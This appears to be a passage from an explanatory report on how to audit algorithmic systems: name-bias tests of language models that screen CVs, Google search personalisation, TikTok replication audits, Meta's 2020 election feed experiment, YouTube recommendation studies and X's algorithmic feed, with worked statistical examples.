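Random variation can also harm applicants without favouring any group. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs. Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than running the same name again did, mostly in the sentence on how well the person suited the job. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the name could change the result, but not consistently in favour of one group, so an audit that compares only group averages would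 miss the effect.

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand applicants

Scoring each CV many times reduces the noise, but it doesn't add applicants to the sample. If an auditor scores one nurse's CV 1,000 times under each of two names, the average gap in scores will be a very precise estimate for that CV, but the gap for an accountant or another nurse could be quite different.

Suppose an auditor uses n CVs and runs each one m times under both names. Let v be the variance of the true name gap from one CV to another, and w the variance in the measured gap from one run to the next. The standard error of the average gap is:

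standard error = √[v/n + w/(n × m)]

More runs reduce only the second term. If the true gap has a standard deviation of 4 points between CVs, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 10 points, then v is 16 and w is 100. The table shows three ways to collect 1,000 comparisons.

| CVs | Runs of each | Standard error | Standard error if every run counted as a new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
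| 10 | 100 | 1.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With ten CVs, an average gap of 1 point is smaller than its standard error. An analyst who treated the runs as 1,000 separate applicants would calculate a standard error only a third of the gap and report a highly significant bias.

The same reasoning applies to names. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with one name for each group: John Smith, Juan Carlos Rodriguez and Omar Al-Hassan. Repeating the test can't distinguish a reaction to Arabic names from a reaction to the name Omar Al-Hassan. Ul Haq and colleagues used only two names per group on each CV. Gao and colleagues drew on longer lists, but their margins of error account for pairs that share a job posting, not for pairs that share a name. Vohra and Ravikiran accounted for differences between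 individual names, which turned out to be tiny. However, they had only 12 hiring profiles, so their many thousands of requests provide better evidence about those profiles than about CVs in general.

### A better test

An auditor could avoid most of these problems with the following design:

- Use dozens of names per group, from several social backgrounds, matched for age and for how common they are.
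- Put names from every group on every CV, and include weak, average and strong CVs.
- Use the employer's actual job description and instructions, along with several alternative prompts.
- Ask for separate ratings as well as choices between candidates, and randomise the order of the candidates.
- Run each version several times, and compare the effect of changing the name with the effect of changing nothing.
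- Calculate margins of error from the number of CVs and names, not the number of runs.

Auditors should also check that the test can detect a bias of the size they care about. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by adding artificial gaps to data from a medical task. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but a gap of 0.05 as 0.03, with a margin of error that included zero. Without such a check, a finding of no bias may only mean the test was too weak.

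This design can be inexpensive. An audit of 300 CVs, each sent under two names with three prompts and three runs, would take 5,400 requests. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues paid, that would cost about $4 with GPT-6 Luna and $52 with GPT-6.1 Sol. If the gaps varied as much as in the example above and the prompt made no difference, the standard error would be 0.3 points on a 100-point scale.

Finding realistic CVs is harder. Ul Haq and colleagues, Keita and colleagues, and Wilson and Caliskan all took theirs from the same public collection on Kaggle, a website for sharing data. Its uploader says the examples came from a commercial CV-writing site, so they may not resemble what employers receive. Because the studies share this source, agreement between them is weaker evidence than if each had used different CVs. An employer could supply real applications with the names removed, or an auditor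 could recruit volunteers to share their CVs.

Even a good test of a language model doesn't test the whole product that contains it. A recruitment platform adds its own instructions and scoring criteria, and the employer may set a cut-off score. In its reply to Privacy International, Talenteria (2026) said it was using OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models at the time of the test and had since moved to the GPT-5 family. It said it had also replaced broad criteria, such as skills and education, with specific requirements drawn from each job description. Some customers can choose the model, so two employers on the same platform may be using different models.

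Auditors can test the product by opening an employer account, as Privacy International did, and submitting CVs that differ only in the name. They should also run the same CVs through the underlying model on its own. If a gap appears only in the product, and both tests used the same version of the model, the likely cause is the platform's instructions or scoring rules. Neither test shows how real applicants fare, since that also depends on who applies for each job, as Bommasani and colleagues found with pymetrics. The results may also soon be out of date, because Talenteria releases a new version about once a month.

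## Google Search and TikTok: noise and changing systems

A search engine can return different results for the same words the next day, so it is less stable than a hiring platform that releases a new version every month. An auditor has to separate the effect under study from every other reason why two people's results might differ. Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues designed a way to do this for Google in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013).

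Google began personalising results for some account holders in 2005 and for everybody in 2009. Critics feared a "filter bubble", in which people see only what an algorithm expects them to like. The writer Eli Pariser showed that during the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests while others got travel agencies. Like the Apple Card complaints, this comparison shows that people received different outcomes but not why.

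### Why identical searches give different results

Hannak and colleagues identified five sources of false differences and set up a control for each.

| Source | How it produces a difference | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Google constantly updates its index of the web | All accounts run the same search at the same moment |
| Location | Google infers where a user is from the internet address and adds local results | All accounts use addresses from one small block |
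| Data centre | Google's data centres can hold slightly different copies of the index | All searches go to one fixed Google address |
| Company experiments | Google changes the results for some users to see what they click on | One account has an exact duplicate |
| Carry-over | One search affects the results of the next | Each account waits 11 minutes between searches |

They discovered how strong carry-over was by searching from Boston for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The results of the second search included the Boston shop and a page about whether there was one in Hawaii. To measure how long the effect lasts, they used two browsers. In the first they searched for "test", waited and then searched for "touring". In the second they searched only for "touring". When the wait was under ten minutes, the two pages for "touring" had on average seven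 of their ten results in common, because the first browser also got pages about Turing tests. The effect disappeared after ten minutes.

The 11-minute wait keeps one search from affecting the next, so the study measures only personalisation that lasts longer than ten minutes. But real people often search several times in a few minutes, and carry-over affects what they see.

The duplicate account controls for noise from company experiments and from sources that nobody thought of.

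### How much of Google was personal

To measure personalisation for real users, Hannak and colleagues paid 200 people in 43 American states $2 each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant's browser ran 80 searches while logged in to Google, and two newly created accounts ran each search at the same moment. The participants' results differed from the new accounts' results 11.7 percentage points more often than the new accounts' results differed from each other. Hannak and colleagues attribute this difference to personalisation. Searches for companies and politics varied most from person to person, and factual questions such as "what is gout" varied least.

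"Measuring Personalization of Web Search" calls its 11.7% figure a lower bound because the participants' searches used an unencrypted connection, on which Google said it turned off some personalisation. The new accounts used an encrypted one. If Google also built its unencrypted pages slightly differently for everyone, part of the 11.7% would come from the connection rather than from personalisation. The noise control couldn't reveal this, because both new accounts were on the encrypted connection. A third new account on an unencrypted connection would have shown whether the connection changed the results.

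### An example of subtracting the noise

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a long history of reading about politics changes someone's search results. Two identical accounts with no history run the same ten searches, and 10 of the 100 results differ. An account with the history and an account without it then run those searches, and 22 of the 100 results differ. Without the first comparison, the auditor would attribute all 22 differences to the history. Subtracting the 10 differences found between identical accounts gives a better estimate of 12.

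Subtraction slightly understates the effect, because noise would have changed some of the same results anyway. If noise and history act independently, and s is the share of results that history changes, then:

1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − s) = 0.22

This gives an s of 13.3%, so "about 12" is close enough for most purposes.

The larger problem is uncertainty. If every result varied independently, the standard error of the 12 would be about 5 points. But one company experiment can rearrange a whole page, so ten results on a page are not ten separate observations. The auditor needs more pairs, each made up of new accounts. (Running one pair repeatedly would be like scoring one CV a thousand times.) Ten pairs of each kind might give these results:

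| | Differences per 100 results, in ten pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Identical accounts | 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 15, 18 | 10 |
| With and without the history | 14, 17, 19, 20, 21, 23, 24, 25, 27, 30 | 22 |

The variances of the two rows are 17.8 and 22.9. The standard error of the gap is therefore √(17.8/10 + 22.9/10), or 2.0, so the effect is probably between 8 and 16 points. An auditor who ran only one pair of each kind might have got 18 and 14, and concluded that the history made results more alike. A permutation test, which Datta and colleagues used for ads, would also work.

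### What Google responded to

Hannak and colleagues then used automated accounts to find out what caused the personalisation. They varied one feature at a time and ran 120 searches from each account every day for a week. The gender test, for example, used accounts set to male, female and other, plus a second female account as the duplicate. Only the user's location and whether the user was logged in made a measurable difference. They found no measurable difference from the browser, the operating system, the age and gender set on the account, or several days of simulated searching, clicking or browsing.

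They measured the overlap between two pages with the Jaccard index, the number of results on both pages divided by the number on either. Two pages of ten results that share nine have an index of 9/11, or 0.82. For accounts in different states, the average was 0.91, or roughly one changed result for every two pairs of pages. For the same searches on consecutive days, the average was 0.9. Even if Google had ignored location, an auditor who searched from Massachusetts on Monday and California on Tuesday would therefore have found a difference about as large as the true effect of location.

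A fault in the equipment could also have misled the researchers. Nine of the 22 machines they rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia kept receiving links to British websites. These nine had neighbouring internet addresses, which Google had apparently recorded as being in the United Kingdom. If the male accounts had happened to run on these machines and the female accounts elsewhere, the results would have looked like personalisation by gender. The researchers stopped using the data centre.

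Hannak and colleagues could test only some user features, with new accounts and for a short time, so they don't claim that Google ignored all the others. They also warned that their findings might be accurate only for a "small time window". In an extended version with the same title, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) added 100 Bing users and attributed 15.8% of Bing's results to personalisation. They found no noticeable personalisation on DuckDuckGo, whose operator says it doesn't personalise results. This is reassuring because a faulty method might have found some there too.

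Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) confirmed in a later Google audit, *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, that logged-in users got more personalised results. The amount of personalisation also varied over time after an event, so even a percentage from a well-controlled audit should be reported with the date it was measured.

### Repeating the TikTok audits

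In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tested how well audit findings last by trying to repeat two audits of the For You page, TikTok's feed of recommended videos. In the original audits, Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman (2022) and Karan Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to find out which actions lead TikTok to personalise a feed. The new team collected its data in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman collected theirs.

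The repeat took five months and about nine person-months of work. Some of the trouble came from the original audits. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video. One audit had also given its accounts an interest in a sports event that had ended long before the repeat.

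The remaining problems came from TikTok, which had changed the code of its web pages and did so again several times during the repeat. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a live stream, so the researchers had to adapt their scripts to handle both. TikTok also banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers dropped the country from the audit. They suspect that their proxy servers led to the bans, as some were not in the countries that the provider had claimed.

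The new audit ran pairs of accounts in 17 scenarios. In most of them, both accounts watched videos, but one also did something extra, such as liking certain videos or watching them for longer. Each account had four sessions of up to 250 videos, about a day apart. Several of the earlier findings did not recur:

| | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Action with the strongest effect | Following a creator | Watching a video for longer |
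| Watching compared with liking | About equal | Watching was stronger |
| Watching more than 75% of a video | Little further effect | A strong further effect when the account watched for four times the video's length |
| Videos that matched the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |
| Similarity of the feeds of two identical accounts | 35% | 10% |

The noise in the last row matters for all the other rows. If identical accounts share 35% of their videos, a treatment that randomly replaces a fifth of one account's feed reduces the overlap to 28%, which an auditor might well notice, but if they share 10%, the same treatment reduces it only to 8%. The baseline also varied within the new audit. Mosnar and colleagues put the similarity between identical accounts at 10% or 11% on average, but at 25% to 38% for the American accounts in their comparison of countries. An auditor therefore can't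 measure the noise once and apply the figure to every experiment.

The findings may have changed because TikTok altered its recommender or because people were posting different videos. The new team had also changed the method, choosing broader interests and correcting what it considered mistakes, such as having accounts watch a smaller percentage of each video they were supposed to like than of the other videos. Because the earlier teams hadn't published the videos their accounts received, Mosnar and colleagues couldn't tell a change in the recommender from a change in the videos available.

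Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers ran 13 of the 17 scenarios only once, although they saw no significant differences in the ones they repeated. The new ranking of actions also depends on small shifts. Between the first 125 videos and the last 125, feeds became about 2 percentage points less similar to the control accounts' feeds when accounts watched random videos for longer, and 1.5 points more similar when accounts followed creators. A different measure, the popularity of the recommended videos, gave no consistent ranking. The 2025 results give good reason to doubt that the earlier ranking still holds, but they are weak evidence for a new one.

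### Likes that may not have counted

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. Mosnar and colleagues used it to request the data on their automated accounts. TikTok's records of what the accounts had watched matched the scripts almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts.

TikTok might have detected the scripts and discarded their actions. But the researchers found the same gap for ordinary accounts that had used only the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. The website is therefore a likelier cause than bot detection. (Whether scripts behave like real users in other ways is a separate problem.)

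The gap undermines the comparison between watching and liking, because TikTok recorded the watching and may have ignored the liking. If an action that doesn't register has no effect, then roughly:

measured effect = share of actions that register × true effect

Suppose liking videos adds 12 percentage points to the share of videos that match an account's interests. The auditor will measure only 3 points if a quarter of the likes register, and zero if none do, however many accounts take part. An action that stopped registering on the website between 2021 and 2025 would appear to have lost its influence even if TikTok's recommender had not changed.

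The recommender may have used likes that are missing from the data, since the copy TikTok provides may be incomplete. One result suggests that some likes did count. Accounts that liked videos on certain topics initially received fewer videos on those topics than accounts that had watched such videos for longer, but after about 1,000 videos they received more. If TikTok had ignored the likes, these accounts would have given it no sign of their interests, so either some likes counted or the share of matching videos can rise that much for unrelated reasons.

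An auditor can avoid the website by using the phone app, though this is harder to automate. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that operates TikTok's Android app and learns by trial and error which actions bring up more videos on a chosen topic. The program got TikTok to show about twice as much negative content on mental health as in a comparison run. Auditors who use the app should still request the account data, because TikTok could change what it records in the app too.

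### Emergency changes during Meta's election experiment

A platform's system can change during a study even when the platform is cooperating with the researchers. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 American election. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group of consenting Facebook users saw posts in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept the usual algorithmically ranked feed. According to Tech Policy Press's *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, but people who used it were not significantly less polarised. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, cited the findings as evidence that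 its algorithms had no detectable effect on polarisation.

During the experiment, however, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these changes altered the control group's feed and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using separate Facebook data on more than a thousand news sources, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from election day (3 November 2020) to 8 March 2021.

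Their letter doesn't calculate how much of the original result this could explain, but a rough estimate is possible. By their account, the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is 100, the ranked feed's share is 59.1. Suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and did not affect the chronological feed:

- If the changes were in place throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have scored 59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8, or 22% less than the chronological feed.
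- If they began on election day, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The ordinary ranked feed would have scored 59.1 / (40/91 + 51/91 × 0.76) = 68.3, or 32% less.

On these assumptions, the emergency changes account for between a fifth and a half of the reduction. Without them, the ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, though by a smaller margin.

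The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The 24% comes from comparing different months without a control group, and people may have read other kinds of news after the election. Bagchi and colleagues note that false claims may instead have surged after the vote, in which case the changes had a larger effect than 24%. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting.

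*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), another study from the collaboration with Meta, supports the view that the changes mattered. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, exposure to misinformation generally fell in periods of intense moderation. David Lazer, who also worked on the Google study, told Northeastern Global News that the measures had "pretty dramatic effects" but that Facebook had changed too many things at once to tell which mattered. He said misinformation fell steeply just before the election. If the measures were already working by then, the months Bagchi and colleagues used as their baseline were not entirely normal either.

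The public doesn't know when most of the measures were in force. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, found descriptions of 12 of them in a leaked memo he had helped write for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud on 30 November, and stopped some demotions of likely hate speech and incitement in early December. It brought both back after the attack on 6 January. The control group therefore used several versions of the feed over three months.

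*Is big tech harming society?* (Graham, 2024) reports that the original researchers, in their reply, accepted that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, but insisted that the results still hold. Meta said it had told the researchers about the changes at the time. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, *Science*, which had published the experiment, ran an editorial headed "Context matters in social media" alongside the letter. Graham thinks the changes probably caused the reduction in misinformation, which goes further than the letter's claim that they may explain a considerable part of it.

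Both sides have a point because they are defending different claims. The experiment has good internal validity for the effect of replacing the feed Facebook ran in those months, because the groups were randomly assigned and lived through the same election. The emergency changes don't undo that, but they weaken the claim that the result describes Facebook's ordinary algorithm, which is how many readers understood it. That is a problem of external validity, which recruiting more users would not have solved.

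Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, also argues that nobody can replicate the 2020 experiments because the platforms are already so different. Instagram, for example, moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes further changes at Facebook. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the algorithmic feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction. This doesn't contradict the Meta result, because the platform, the algorithm and the period were all different.

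### Designing an audit for a system that changes

Running the treated and control accounts at the same time is the most basic protection, but it cancels out only changes that affect both groups equally, such as an index update at Google. Meta's emergency measures affected the groups unequally because they altered the ranked feed directly and the chronological feed at most indirectly, for instance if people had fewer false stories to share.

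Researchers can detect uneven changes by estimating the effect separately for each week. Guess and colleagues had randomly assigned groups throughout their experiment, so they could compare the effect on untrustworthy content before and after election day. If the ranked feed's advantage was much smaller in early October than in late November, that would support Bagchi and colleagues. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because the election also changed what people posted, but it would be stronger evidence than a 24% drop with no control group.

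Results also need dates and as much information about the version as an auditor can get. Platforms rarely publish version numbers for their algorithms, so the auditor should record the following instead:

- the date and time of every search or session
- whether the account used the website or the app, and which version of the app
- the location that the platform appears to have inferred
- the complete list of items the platform showed, in order.

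Mosnar and colleagues could have used that list from an earlier audit to check how much the available videos had changed. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes consistently, because researchers now register their plans in advance and platforms have no equivalent practice.

Repeating an audit shows whether a finding still holds, but measuring the change between two audits takes more data than measuring the effect in either one. Suppose an effect is 5 points in one year and 3 points three years later, each with a standard error of 2. The change is 2 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, so these results don't show that the effect has disappeared, even though only the earlier one is statistically significant. To reduce the standard error of the change to 2, the auditor would need about twice as many pairs in each year.

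If the method also has to change, the auditor should run the old and new versions on the same days at least once. If their results differ, the change in method explains at least part of the difference between the audits. If their results match each other but not the earlier ones, the platform or its content has probably changed.

Finally, auditors need to confirm that each action registered. They can reload the page to see whether a like is still there, and request the data for a few trial accounts before the main experiment. They can also include a treatment known to work. In a Google audit, for example, accounts in two distant states should get different local results, and if they don't, something is wrong with the setup.

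If some actions still fail, dropping the affected accounts is risky because they may differ from the rest in other ways that led the platform to reject their actions. It is safer to compare the full groups as assigned, then divide the difference by the share of actions that registered. In the example above, dividing 3 points by a quarter recovers the true effect of 12. This also multiplies the margin of error by four, so an auditor who discovers the problem only after the experiment may have too little data to draw a useful conclusion about likes.

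## YouTube: separating the algorithm from the user

The automated accounts in the TikTok audits followed scripts, but real people choose what to watch, and a platform's recommendations depend on those choices. If someone's viewing becomes more extreme, the recommendations may have caused the change, or the person may have wanted those videos anyway. Researchers have argued about this most in the case of YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70% of viewing time.

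The 70% doesn't show how much viewing the recommendations cause. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, so counting clicks probably overstates the effect of the recommendation. Studies of YouTube have measured three different quantities:

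- what YouTube offers people
- what people watch
- what people would have watched otherwise.

The effect of the recommendations is the difference between what people watch and what they would have watched without them.

### Following links without a viewer

For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019 and sorted 349 channels into mainstream media and three political communities. "Intellectual Dark Web" hosts discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. "Alt-lite" hosts deny being white supremacists but flirt with similar ideas, and "Alt-right" hosts promote such ideas.

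The researchers then simulated a viewer who starts at one channel and follows five recommendations at random. YouTube recommended whole channels as well as single videos. About 4% of the simulated viewers who started in the Alt-lite came across an Alt-right channel through channel recommendations, but only about 0.05% did through video recommendations. Even the 0.05% may be too high, because over 75% of the video recommendations led to channels outside the study, which the simulation ignored.

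The simulated viewer had no viewing history, so the study measured only recommendations that were not personalized. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues said this kept them from making bold claims about the algorithm. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) reports the same gap in most of the early research.

The comments on the videos provided evidence about real people. Among those who commented a little on Alt-right channels in 2018, 23.3% had earlier commented on Alt-lite channels but not on the other communities' channels. This suggests that people move towards more extreme channels, but a comment doesn't show how its writer found the video.

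### Accounts that accept every recommendation

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, gave their automated accounts a viewing history. Each of 100,000 accounts watched 100 videos from one of five political groups, from "very left" to "very right", for 30 seconds each. It then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row. To score a video, the researchers looked at people who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many well-known right-wing figures (R) and left-wing figures (L) those people followed:

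slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

YouTube clearly responded to the history. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left-wing for 58% of the very-left ones. But following recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. The average slant of the matching videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left ones.

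The share of recommendations from "problematic" channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and about 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation. Small shares add up over many recommendations. If each recommendation has an independent 2% chance of coming from a problematic channel, about 33% of accounts that follow 20 recommendations will encounter at least one such channel (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The "problematic" label is also broad, covering categories called "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" as well as "WhiteIdentitarian", so an account that encountered one of these channels did not necessarily encounter extremism.

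The researchers' summary became more cautious after the preprint. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), the preprint, said YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published version reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity but keeps the finding about problematic channels. It also acknowledges that the accounts always followed recommendations and that the researchers had no data on what real users click.

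### Records of real viewing

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers who mainly watched far-right news channels made up about 0.05% of users. They were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that they had a taste for such material but doesn't show where that taste came from.

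About 36% of far-right views came directly after another YouTube video, and 41% came from outside YouTube. The researchers treated only the 36% as possible evidence of recommendations. But another 8% came from the YouTube homepage, which also consists largely of recommendations. Some people who clicked from one video to the next would presumably have found the second video anyway, so the combined 44% doesn't measure how many views recommendations caused.

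Far-right videos did not become more common later in sessions of 20 or more videos, as they should have if recommendations steadily pushed people to the right. This is evidence against a rapid shift, but 80% of sessions contained only one video, and a slow change over many visits wouldn't appear within any single session. The monthly records partly fill this gap. Only about 1% of people who mainly watched centrist news in one month mainly watched the far right in the next, and the far-right audience did not grow over the four years.

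Browsing records don't include the recommendations people ignored. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) captured those too in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that saved the recommendations beside each video. Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of all participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos.

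To count "rabbit holes", the researchers applied four conditions, one after another:

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was a more extreme type of channel than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

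The subscription conditions remove people who had already chosen this kind of content, but they may also remove some of the effect the researchers were looking for. If YouTube recommended an extremist channel to someone in 2018 and they subscribed, every later visit would count as their own choice. The error resembles controlling for a diploma in the Duke Power case. Chen and colleagues recognise the problem, call their figures a lower bound and make no causal claim.

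The 3% of participants is consistent with Haroon and colleagues' 36% of accounts because the automated accounts accepted whatever was recommended next, while real people rarely accepted recommendations of this kind unless they were already watching similar channels.

### How counterfactual bots work

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to combine real viewing histories with the control that automated accounts allow. They took 125 histories of 120 videos each from a panel of American desktop users. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 came from the small far-right group. The experiment had four steps:

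1. Four automated accounts, all logged in to Google, watch the first 60 videos in one person's history. YouTube now has the same information about each account.
2. One account goes on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three choose 60 videos from the recommendations. One always takes the "up next" video, another picks at random from the sidebar, and the last picks at random from the homepage.
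4. The researchers score every video's partisanship by its channel and compare the accounts.

They repeated this two or three times for most histories, since identical accounts don't get identical recommendations. For each comparison they calculated:

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive number means the person's own viewing was further to the right than the videos a passive follower of recommendations would have seen. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's viewing history. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them would add 0.06 to 0.09, which is large given that the partisanship scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. The researchers concluded that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. A separate experiment with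 far-left histories gave similar results.

They also tested whether YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has lost interest in them. Automated accounts copied a far-right viewer's history for 30 videos, then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

Logging in may matter for other audits as well. In trial runs, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that recommendations matched the viewing history differently for logged-out accounts than for logged-in ones. Haroon and colleagues used logged-out accounts, and their results suggested a right-wing bias. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports the opposite from 360 logged-in Google accounts. The two audits also chose their videos and measured political slant differently,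 so logging in is only one possible explanation.

### What the bots assume

The method assumes that YouTube treats the automated accounts as it would treat the person. The accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and watched each video for half as long as the person had. They also replayed histories from October 2021 to December 2022 on YouTube as it was in early 2023. The researchers doubt that these differences mattered much, but can't rule out that they did. They did test whether leaving out subscriptions mattered, by having the accounts for the 17 heaviest far-right histories subscribe to each person's favourite channels, and found that it made little difference.

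A more serious assumption is that the person's next 60 videos show what that person would have watched without recommendations. The person watched those videos on ordinary YouTube and may have found many of them by clicking on recommendations. Someone who is offered mostly moderate videos can still pick out the extreme ones.

Suppose a woman watches 100 videos. She finds 60 through searches and links, and 6 of those are extreme. She finds the other 40 through recommendations and picks 8 extreme ones, although only 5% of the recommendations are extreme. Without recommendations, she would have found those 40 videos by searching too, and 4 would have been extreme. The designs would give these results for her:

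| What the study measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Extreme videos among those YouTube offers | 5% |
| Extreme videos among those she watches | 14% |
| Extreme views that follow a recommendation | 8 of 14 |
| Her viewing minus that of an account that picks recommendations at random | +9 points |
| Her viewing minus what she would have watched without recommendations | +4 points |

The +9 would correctly count as evidence that recommendations are moderate compared with her tastes, but they still raised her extreme viewing from 10 videos to 14. If, without recommendations, she would instead have found 10 extreme videos among the last 40 by searching, recommendations would have lowered her total from 16 to 14. The counterfactual bots would produce the same +9 in both cases.

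The experiment is therefore good evidence that far-right viewers would have watched more moderate videos if they had passively accepted recommendations, but much weaker evidence about how recommendations affect people who choose among them. Researchers could test that effect more directly by recruiting volunteers and using a browser extension to hide recommendations from a random half.

Even that experiment would miss past influence. If years of recommendations gave someone a taste for far-right videos, hiding the recommendations today wouldn't remove the taste, and the bots would copy it as the person's own preference. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tests whether recommendations change attitudes by giving real people either a balanced set or one slanted towards the views in the last video they watched. The effects were limited,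 but each participant chose at most five videos in one session, so the experiment can't show what several years of recommendations would do.

### Before and after 2019

The studies also looked at different versions of YouTube. In 2019 the company changed its recommendations to reduce "borderline" content, and it later said the change had halved the time people spent watching such content from recommendations.

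| Study | Period | Who chose the videos | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | May–July 2019 | A simulation, at random | Alt-right channels reachable, but rarely through video recommendations |
| Haroon and colleagues | By early 2022 | Automated accounts that always followed "up next" | Little rise in extremity, more problematic channels |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues' browsing study | 2016–2019 | Real people | No rise in far-right viewing within sessions |
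| Chen and colleagues | July–December 2020 | Real people | 3% followed a recommendation into a "rabbit hole" |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues' counterfactual bots | Early 2023 | Copies of real people and automated accounts | Recommendations more moderate than far-right viewers' own choices |

Tufekci was writing about YouTube in 2018, and the only one of these studies with viewing data from before 2019 has no record of what YouTube recommended. The later studies make it unlikely that YouTube was still sending large numbers of ordinary viewers to extremist channels, but they can't show that the original accusation was wrong.

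### Two feeds for the same person

An auditor of X, formerly Twitter, has an advantage because the platform offers a chronological feed as well as an algorithmic one. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) studied which accounts gained visibility, using data that another team had collected in February 2023. That team collected both feeds at the same moments from 806 American users.

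Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones from the algorithmic feed, whatever the user's politics. Among 376 participants chosen to balance left and right, Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 and the algorithmic feeds of 179. The advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared when the researchers controlled for Musk's replies and retweets, verification, and how agitating an account's posts were.

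This suggests that the algorithm did not reward right-wing politics as such, but users may still have seen a politically skewed feed. If Musk mostly replied to right-leaning accounts and the algorithm promoted the accounts he replied to, users would still see more right-leaning posts. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* applies a similar check, comparing the skew in automated accounts' feeds with the skew that likes, views and other engagement figures would predict.

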